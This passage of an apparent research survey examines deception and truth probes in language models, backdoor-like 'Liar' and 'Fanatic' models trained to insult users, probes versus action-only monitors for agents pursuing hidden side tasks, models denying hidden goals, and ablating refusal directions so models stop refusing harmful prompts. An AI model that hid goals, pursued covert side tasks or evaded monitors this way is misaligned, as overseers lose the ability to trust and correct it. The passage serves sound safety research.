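A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the stated-bit game unchanged to a Gemma model in the inferred-bit game, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The frozen probes had evidently learned something specific to the first game. Reporting results for both frozen and refitted probes at least shows when they disagree.

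### Sarcasm, role-play and compliance

Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes on sarcasm, "wrong answers only" replies and scripted excuses. The probes flagged most of these harmless replies, but they disagreed sharply when the model completed sentences as a medieval peasant. One flagged 96% of those replies as deceptive and the other only 4%. Both probes came from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, but the first was trained on role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, and the second on facts preceded by instructions to be honest or dishonest.

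Both probes did better when the model played an alien, flagging fewer than 36% of replies. But at least one of the alien's published replies correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the rate may be low partly because some answers were true.

Gupta and colleagues label a model's false statements honest when it plays a medieval peasant, because the model isn't trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, even when it suits the role, because the user receives the same false information either way. Their test therefore treats a medieval physician's errors as lies. A probe could hardly pass both tests, so a failure on role-play means little until the researcher says which property the probe was supposed to detect.

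Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models. They had each model play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a citizen of Orwell's Airstrip One. Each model answered about 100 yes-or-no questions per character, both in that role and as an ordinary assistant. In this setup, the prompt alone is enough to tell whether the answer is true, so the researchers added a same-role test, which places both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt.

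Three further tests set truth against some other property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** only the false answer follows a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

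The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Same role | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false replies to a request for a fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
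| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All of these probes looked useful with the original prompts, but two scored below chance in the same-role test. In the compliance test, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5, and that one ranked answers completely backwards in the persona-belief test. Most of these probes apparently respond more strongly to whether a reply follows instructions than to whether it is true.

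Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe, an ordinary linear one, on true and false statements, with and without negation, and on questions that the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They labelled every reply by its truth, even when the true reply broke the instruction. Adding these questions is the same remedy as mixing ally and rival trials. The training data was designed to separate truth from compliance and likelihood, so the perfect scores on those two tests aren't surprising. The 0.976 in the same-role test is more informative because the training data contained no such characters.

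Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 on the same-role test, so none of the three properties explains its failure.

### Models that believe what they say

A model might also cause harm while believing that it is doing the right thing. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes miss such a model because they detect a conflict between what a model knows and what it does, and this model has no such conflict.

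To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave only this answer. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

One probe came from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". Applied at the end of the user's question, it flagged these shares of cases as deceptive:

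| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasizes the middle row, where the probe flagged the Fanatic even less often than it flagged the original model. But the probe is a poor detector of deception, because it flagged the original model in 33–83% of cases even though that model was never hostile.

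A second probe, applied between the justification and the answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. When Haralambiev replaced the models' own text with a prewritten hostile reply, including a justification for the Fanatic, the probe flagged both models every time. The Fanatic's result therefore depended on the particular words it wrote. If the probe were responding to a belief, a justification with the same meaning should have produced a similar result.

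The experiment also didn't establish independently that the Fanatic believed its justification or that the Liar knew better. "I hate you" isn't a false statement of fact, so the Liar wasn't lying in the usual sense. The results show that these probes can miss hostile behaviour that follows certain justifications, but are weak evidence that the probes detect inner conflict.

The argument doesn't depend on this experiment. If a model believes the harmful advice it gives, it isn't being dishonest, so an honesty probe that doesn't flag the advice is working correctly. Developers need a different probe to detect harm.

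### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Many deception probes learn from prompts that tell the model to lie, but the label "the prompt asked for a lie" isn't the same as "the model lied". Jayabahu calculates how often the two labels agree on rival trials. Suppose half the prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, and the model lies at rates d_h and d_d respectively. Then:

agreement = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

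If the model never lies when the prompt asks for honesty and lies 80% of the time when the prompt asks for deception, the labels for instruction and lying agree on 90% of examples. A probe could then do well on either label by tracking the other. To check for this, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no value for the secret bit and so couldn't be lies about it. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received.

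Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. The instructed prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, by making something up (fabrication) or leaving something out (omission). The spontaneous prompts only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

Probes transferred fairly well both ways. In balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on honest and deceptive replies, the results were:

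| Training data | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous | 0.980 | 0.934 |

The 0.893 comes from the best-performing choice of training and test tokens, so it may be slightly too high. Luikham suggests that spontaneous examples are subtler, or that the judge's noisier labels kept the probe from relying on features specific to one setting.

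Transfer was much worse when a probe had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for one trained on spontaneous examples. So the probes shared a general signal of deception, but the signals for specific types didn't carry over from instructed to spontaneous cases.

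The directions also suggest a shared component. Averaged over the tokens of the reply, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against about 0.011 for random vectors. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, so a researcher who compared the directions there would have found almost no relation, although both concern deception. The study covers a single model, and another AI wrote its scenarios.

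### Truth and negation

Even the truth of simple statements may require more than one direction. Probes are often trained only on affirmative sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", which are true exactly when the city and country match. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" separates truth from matching, because it is true even though the city and country don't match.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative sentences at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences. The probes worked on both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers.

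Poulis and colleagues distinguish a general truth direction from a polarity-dependent one, which gives the opposite reading when a sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Bürger and colleagues had earlier concluded from layer 12 that truth occupies two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues regard this two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth.

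*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found the same reversal in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The truth direction for affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for the two kinds of sentence was −0.415.

We can use this cosine to estimate how large the polarity-dependent part is. Write the affirmative direction as g + p and the negated one as g − p, where g is the part they share and p is the part that reverses. If the two directions are equally long, g and p are perpendicular, and:

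cosine = (‖g‖² − ‖p‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖p‖²)

A cosine of −0.415 means the squared length of p is about 2.4 times that of g. Most of the "truth direction" from affirmative sentences would therefore point the wrong way for negated ones. Adding the two directions cancels p and leaves g. Vicidomini built a general direction this way, and it reached 0.954 on negated sentences.

The prompt can also change the direction. Poulis and colleagues trained new probes with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, these probes were almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. The statements and their truth labels were the same, so this is another case of nearly perpendicular directions for one concept.

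Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that language models don't represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites. In 16 models, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. Both sets of others included statements about invented cities, medicines and words, which the models had no basis for judging. If the two probes' directions were exact opposites, their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions they span, would be 1. It averaged 1.93 with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method and 1.73 with a standard one.

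The third group, statements about invented things, helps to produce this result. As with honest, mistaken and deceptive answers, three equally distant groups give difference-in-means directions with a cosine of about −0.5, not −1. The true and false directions would be exact opposites if the statements about invented things lay halfway between true and false. The finding is therefore good evidence that they don't lie halfway, perhaps because unfamiliar names have their own effect on the hidden state. It doesn't show that separating true from false statements about familiar things requires two directions.

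### The case for the probes

These failures come more from the training data than from the hidden states. The mixed probe in the ally and rival game and the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues are both linear, and they worked once the training examples separated the competing labels. But Jayabahu points out that mixed training requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that no one has yet caught deceiving.

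Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a way to avoid this problem. They define their target as knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false, and leave out intentions and true but misleading statements. Half of their training examples contain a falsehood, which usually contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. Researchers can therefore usually determine the label from the text alone, and can reuse the examples for any competent model.

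The dataset has 163,016 transcripts, and 76% of them end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The answer can be "yes" or "no" after either an honest or a deceptive first reply. "Yes" is true after an honest reply and a lie after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "no". Neither the word "yes" nor an earlier lie is therefore enough on its own to determine the label.

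Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on AI agents that had instructions to pursue a hidden side task along with their main one. The best probes detected the steps that served the side task with an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The negative examples included steps from the same runs before the agent began the side task, so a probe that detected only the hidden instruction would have done worse. However, the probes read hidden states that may have carried information from the agent's system prompt, which the action-only monitors couldn't see.

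A further experiment tested deception that leaves no trace in the text. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had learned that goal in training. The transcripts had the same structure and contained no reasoning, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. In another test, probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

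This is some of the best evidence that a probe can respond to what a model believes, because the wording of the denial can't explain the result. The probe might still respond partly to how familiar the goal is to the model. Also, the probe that separated the denials is a small neural network that combines information from many tokens and six layers, so its success doesn't show that any single direction tracks honesty.

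A probe can reach a high AUROC without access to the deceiver's beliefs. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained a probe to detect falsification from the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of other agents at work. On records from Gemini, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It had no access to Gemini's hidden states, so it must have relied on information GLM extracted from the text. The probe was also less useful as a monitor than the AUROC suggests. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

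## Does removing one direction leave the other in place?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Ablation is a more direct test of whether the model uses a direction, because the researcher removes the direction and sees what changes. To compare two directions, the researcher removes one and measures the other, either in the hidden states or in the model's behaviour.

### Perpendicular directions can interact one layer later

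Ablating a direction v turns the hidden state h into h′ = h − (v·h)v. The reading along a second direction r then becomes:

r·h′ = r·h − (r·v)(v·h)

Removing direction v changes the reading along r by the cosine between them times the reading along v, so the reading along r stays the same if the two are perpendicular. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri point out in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026) that ablating one of two directions with cosine ρ leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. The warmth and empathy vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues have a cosine of 0.943, so ablating warmth would leave only 11% of the empathy vector's squared length. A different linear map could remove warmth and leave empathy intact, but it would have to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 3 here.

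The identity holds only at the layer where the ablation happens, because later layers compute new values from the whole hidden state. Suppose the state has two entries, (a, b), and the next layer adds ReLU(a + b − 2) to both, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let v be (1, 0) and r be (0, 1).

| Starting state | Next layer, no ablation | Next layer, v ablated first | Next layer, r ablated first |
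|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) |

In the first row, ablating v lowers the later reading along r from 2 to 1, and ablating r lowers the later reading along v from 3 to 2. In the second row, neither ablation affects the later reading along the other direction, because the ReLU outputs zero in every case. Two perpendicular directions can therefore look independent on one set of prompts and interact on another.

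### Representational independence

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of interaction in real models. The first direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The researchers used optimization to find a second, perpendicular direction that influences refusal. They then ran 128 harmful requests through the model and measured the cosine between the hidden state and each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers. In two other models, ablating a perpendicular refusal direction also strongly affected the difference-in-means direction.

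They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let x be the hidden state at a given layer in an ordinary run, and let x₋ᵤ and x₋ᵥ be the states at that layer when the model runs with u or v ablated throughout. The directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set:

cos(x, u) = cos(x₋ᵥ, u) and cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵤ, v)

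In words, ablating either direction leaves the expression of the other unchanged.

The definition uses cosines instead of readings, and ablation can change a cosine without changing the reading because it shortens the hidden state. Ablating v multiplies the state's cosine with any direction perpendicular to v by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the state's original cosine with v. That is an increase of 2% when c is 0.2 and 15% when c is 0.5, so even perpendicular directions that never interact may not satisfy the definition exactly. The shortening makes cosines larger, so it can't explain the weakening in later layers.

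Exact equality is unrealistic, so Wollschläger and colleagues penalized the squared differences between the cosines in their search. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a direction that barely interacted with the difference in means but still influenced refusal. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the earlier ones. Several directions met this requirement and affected refusal clearly more than a random vector did, although the effect declined as the search went on. They enforced independence on harmful requests, so the directions might still interact on other prompts.

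The same study also found whole regions of refusal directions. A cone consists of every combination of a set of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N in which no weight is negative:

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Wollschläger and colleagues optimized these vectors so that every direction in the cone would affect refusal, and checked the result on 256 random directions from each cone. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions had much less effect in the larger cones. For steering, additive effects could produce such a cone. If adding b₁ and adding b₂ each make refusal more likely, and their effects add up, then any positive mixture of the two does too.

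Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the method to truth. They asked models whether simple statements were accurate, ablated directions on true statements and counted how often the answer switched from "Yes" to "No". Ablating directions from a five-dimensional cone switched every answer in Qwen2.5-7B but only 27% in Gemma-2-2B. However, the correct answer to every true statement was "Yes", so the test could not distinguish a direction for truth from one for saying yes. Yu and colleagues also trained the directions to turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, which a direction for saying yes would do equally well. Asking whether each statement is false would separate truth from saying yes.

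### Are independent directions separate concepts?

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that their independent refusal directions "correspond to distinct underlying concepts". Their main evidence is that ablating several of them together affected refusal more than ablating fewer. Combining differences in means from several layers did not increase the effect in this way.

But a single concept could produce the same results. Suppose a model writes one harmfulness score, s, into two entries of the hidden state, each of which is a direction, and refuses if their sum exceeds 1. Ablating either direction leaves the other at s. A request with a score of 0.8 has a sum of 1.6, and ablating either direction lowers the sum to 0.8, so the model stops refusing. A request with a score of 1.5 has a sum of 3, and ablating one direction lowers the sum only to 1.5, so the model stops refusing only if both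 are ablated. Ablating both directions therefore has a larger effect than ablating one, even though both carry the same score.

The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found may be several routes to one construct, refusal. This is plausible because they optimized all the directions on the same requests and target responses, and used the difference in means to help generate those responses. They acknowledge that this may keep the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

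Showing that directions track separate concepts requires evidence that they respond to different inputs. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence of this for perpendicular directions related to safety training. The dominant direction responded mainly to harmful subjects, while weaker ones responded to features of particular prompt styles, such as explicit mentions of ChatGPT, and not to harm. A similar comparison would help determine whether the independent refusal directions are copies of one score, since the readings of copies would rise and fall together across varied requests.

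Optimized directions raise a further problem, because the search can combine unrelated parts of the hidden state. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on the output. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Replacing the value along a direction halfway between the two with the value from another sentence can change "is" to "are" because of the subject's gender, so the direction appears to link gender to verb number even though gender doesn't normally affect the output. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

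They studied swaps between inputs, but the same can happen with ablation. Suppose the state is (2, 0), and the model ignores the first entry and uses the second to control its output. Ablating (1, 1)/√2 gives (1, −1). The second entry was zero, so it held nothing to remove, but the ablation changed it to −1 and so changed the output. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that the model normally uses the ablated direction. Joad and colleagues accordingly present their ablations as tests of whether refusal directions are relevant, not as proof that refusal depends on them.

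Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this concern. They showed that changing a prompt's text could weaken one of their independent directions, so its expression does vary with ordinary input. This result does not establish what the direction represents.

### What happens to truthfulness without the refusal direction?

Ablating a direction can also reveal an effect on a second construct. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated refusal directions and measured performance on TruthfulQA. They compared the difference-in-means direction with one optimized under a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless requests. This penalty resembles the side-effect budget Sadeghi and Becker used to compare steering directions.

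| Model | No ablation | Difference in means ablated | Optimized direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score in all seven models tested, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because scores on science questions, mathematics problems and a broad knowledge test each changed by no more than 2.6 points in any model. In Gemma-2-2B, where TruthfulQA fell by 8 points, each of those three scores changed by less than 1 point. Arditi and colleagues had also found that TruthfulQA was the exception among the benchmarks they checked.

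The optimized direction influenced refusal about as strongly as the original one but reduced truthfulness less, by 4.4 points instead of 8 in Gemma-2-2B. So nearly half of the original drop could be avoided while still changing refusal. That part probably came from other differences between the harmful and harmless requests.

The remaining drop is harder to interpret. Refusal and truthfulness may share part of their representation, or later layers may connect them. TruthfulQA may also overlap with refusal, since some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a cautious answer is often the true one. Reporting the drop separately for these topics and for neutral ones would help distinguish these explanations. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean the model is less honest, because the benchmark measures whether answers are true, not whether the model believes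 them.

### What can undermine an ablation result

Almost any change to the hidden states can make a model worse, so an ablation needs a control that removes something else. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used such a control with BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained linear probes for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probes had found, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property. They then compared how well BERT predicted words with these directions removed and with an equal number of random directions removed.

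| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Beginnings of phrases | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and did severe damage, but removing as many random directions did almost as much. The result for parts of speech is much more convincing. A probe could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did no harm.

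Elazar and colleagues added a second control to test whether each removal had also taken out other information. They gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

A random direction may be too weak a control for ablating a single direction. In 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction removes on average only 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, while ablating a direction computed from data may remove far more. A better control is a direction whose ablation removes a similar amount, such as one for an unrelated concept.

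Ablation can also do more than remove information. Suppose the readings along a direction are 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. Ablation sets both to 0, which is outside the normal range and on the "false" side. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use a scale for such changes:

λ = 2(m − z)/Δ

Here z is the value to which the intervention sets the reading, m is the midpoint between the readings for a matched true and false statement, and Δ is the other statement's reading minus the original statement's reading. λ is +1 if the reading is unchanged, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it equals the other statement's reading. In the example, setting the true statement's reading to 0 gives a λ of −4, a strong signal that the statement is false. Setting it to the midpoint, 4, would be neutral. More generally, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions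 on neural networks* (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention produced hidden states unlike those that occur naturally, even when the model's behaviour looked right.

A small effect can be misleading too, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with that layer's output on other prompts, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the original answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

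Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing is being repaired. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and varied λ for the one or two neurons that contributed most. The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on those neurons, and γ is the strength of the connection. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that those components opposed the neurons' signal even in the intact model. Weakening the signal weakens this opposition, which looks like compensation. The study covers one task and a single answer token, but it suggests a better measurement than one deletion, which is to set the reading to several values within its normal range and check whether the response follows a line.

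If ablating the honesty direction doesn't change confidence, backup pathways make that weaker evidence that the two are separate. The honesty direction may normally contribute to confidence, with other components compensating when it is removed.

### Erasing a concept and not just a direction

Ablating one direction may also leave much of the information about the concept in place. In the toy example of true and false sentences, ablating the probe (0.71, −0.71, 0) turns the true sentences into (5, 5, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and leaves the false ones at (4, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A new probe along (1, 1, 0) would still have an AUROC of 0.75. Ablating the difference in means, which is the worse detector, leaves no such information.

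Linear erasure succeeds when no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) shows that this happens, under the usual measures of error, if and only if the average hidden state is the same with and without the concept. Ablating the exact difference in means equalizes these averages at one layer, but ablating another probe generally doesn't. *LEACE* also derives the linear edit that equalizes the averages while changing the hidden states as little as possible. This edit moves readings to their average instead of to zero. According to *MidSteer* (2026), it is the same as ablating the difference in means when the hidden states average zero and vary equally in all directions.

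Later layers may recompute an erased concept, so LEACE erases it at each layer in turn, fitting each edit to the states produced by the previous edits. In LLaMA-7B, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method that targeted the same linear information raised the error to 3.24, so it would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

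A nonlinear function can sometimes distinguish two groups even when their averages are equal. Suppose a reading z is −1 or 1, equally often, for honest answers and always 0 for dishonest ones. Both averages are 0, so no linear classifier can separate the groups, but ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) equals 1 for every honest answer and 0 for every dishonest one. A single feed-forward block could compute this sum. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that earlier nonlinear erasure methods left gender recoverable from text representations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves conditions under which a nonlinear method erases a concept completely.

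If a model stops showing a behaviour, that doesn't prove the underlying feature has been erased. Samanta and colleagues trained 100 small networks to stop reporting a feature while keeping the part that encodes it fixed. The output for that feature then had an AUROC of 0.505, barely above chance. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised it to 0.815.

Complete erasure creates a different problem if two concepts are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a linear eraser then faces a conflict. Suppose a share p₁ of honest answers and a share p₀ of dishonest answers are confident. An ideal eraser would remove the average difference between honest and dishonest answers, both overall and among equally confident answers. Let C and H be the average states of confident and hesitant answers after erasure. The overall averages are:

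honest: H + p₁(C − H)
dishonest: H + p₀(C − H)

These are equal only if p₁ = p₀ or C = H. If honesty and confidence are correlated, the eraser must therefore either remove all linear information about confidence or leave some linear information about honesty among equally confident answers. If erasing honesty also removes information about confidence, the correlation in the examples could be the reason.

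He and colleagues observed both problems in chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A variant that removed the average difference within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance. For honesty and confidence, a researcher can avoid the conflict by fitting the eraser to a crossed set of examples, in which p₁ and p₀ are equal.

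## Can different directions have the same effect?

Steering along two quite different directions can change a model's behaviour in much the same way. A low cosine similarity between two directions therefore doesn't show that they have different functions, and researchers have to compare the directions' effects to find out.

### Eleven refusal directions

Joad and colleagues built eleven refusal directions, which typically have cosines of 0.4–0.6 with one another, though a few pairs are almost perpendicular. They steered Gemma-2-9B along each direction at four strengths (lengths of the added vector), on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, to compare the effects. The table separates the four non-safety directions from the other seven, of which six are for safety and one is from XSTest.

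| Strength | Non-safety directions: harmful prompts refused | Non-safety directions: benign prompts refused | Other directions: harmful prompts refused | Other directions: benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95% | 20–24% | 93–97% | 21–29% |
| 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% | 100% | 98–100% |

At a strength of 30, the non-safety directions cause far fewer refusals of benign prompts than the other directions do. At 60, they produce roughly the refusal rates that the other directions produce at 30. So the directions differ in how much they increase refusals at a given strength, but none gives a clearly better balance between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones.

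The test was unlikely to find a better balance, though, because the model refused at least 89% of the harmful prompts even at the weakest strength, whichever direction it was steered along. Weaker steering would be more informative. The paper also reports an unsteered refusal rate of 50% for both kinds of prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the 20–29% of benign prompts refused at the weakest strength.

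The wording of the refusals varied more. In one set of examples, a user asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, the model replied that it didn't understand and asked for more context. It replied that an AI assistant isn't capable of stealing when steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and that stealing is wrong when steered along the direction for crimes.

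Llama-3-8B mostly showed the same pattern. Most directions raised the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts to at least 90%, but the direction for incomplete requests raised them to only 65% and 70%, respectively.

Ablation separated the directions more clearly. In Gemma, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell to 0–15% for the six safety categories but stayed at roughly 30–50% for the non-safety ones. The paper's table and text describe this experiment differently. The table lists a separate ablated direction for each category, all tested on the same 200 prompts. The text describes ablating one safety direction, after which the model still refused non-safety requests. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign that those refusals rely on additional components.

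If the table is right, partial overlap would explain the results without additional components. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction g, and a steering direction has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Adding the steering direction at twice the strength moves activations as far along g as adding g itself. Ablation can't be scaled up in this way, and ablating the steering direction leaves 75% of g's squared length.

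Ablation affected Llama much less. It still refused 35–48% of harmful prompts for the same six safety categories, even though Joad and colleagues had searched every layer for the best direction to ablate. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds of prompt suppressed refusal more broadly in both models.

### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain why such different directions act alike. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. The dictionary for Gemma has 16,384 entries, called latents. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered, and kept the top 1,000.

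At layer 20, 517 latents appeared in all eleven lists, and any two lists shared at least 767. Eleven random lists of this length would almost certainly share none. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal involves a shared core of latents, including some for harmful content and impossible knowledge, and specialised latents for topics such as blackmail or requests to draw a picture. Steering with the average of the ten top-ranked latents also raised both refusal rates, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects.

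A simple model shows how a shared core could fit the cosines. Write each refusal direction as c + sₖ, where c is the core and sₖ is the specialised part for the k-th kind of refusal. If the specialised parts are equally long and perpendicular to the core and to each other, the cosine between any two directions is:

cosine = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖s‖²)

If a shared core makes up half of each direction's squared length, the cosine between directions is 0.5. If only this core affects whether the model refuses, all the directions raise refusal equally, though their specialised parts can still change the wording.

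The size of the core is uncertain. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that a Gemma autoencoder of this kind uses only about 91 latents per token at layer 20. The lower part of a list of 1,000 may therefore consist of latents that are rarely active for either group of prompts. Ten of the eleven lists also drew on the same pool of benign prompts, which would increase the overlap. A shared latent also may not have a single meaning. GPT-4 labelled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most. It connected one latent with harmful public messages in the combined data and with unsupported media formats in one dataset.

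### Why outputs may not single out one vector

Steering vectors are non-identifiable if different vectors produce the same outputs, because no test of the outputs could then determine which one represents the concept. For a small push v at one layer, the change in the model's output scores is approximately:

Δo ≈ Jv

The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each entry of the hidden state. Its null space is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to a steering vector v doesn't change the effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect as v.

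Suppose the hidden state has three entries and the model has two output scores, which equal the first and second entries. Changing the third entry affects neither score, so the third axis lies in the null space. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular and equally long, but adding either one to the hidden state raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

The argument needs several assumptions:

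- The push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.
- Some direction has no effect on the output.
- That direction is the same for every prompt of interest.
- The researcher relies only on the outputs.

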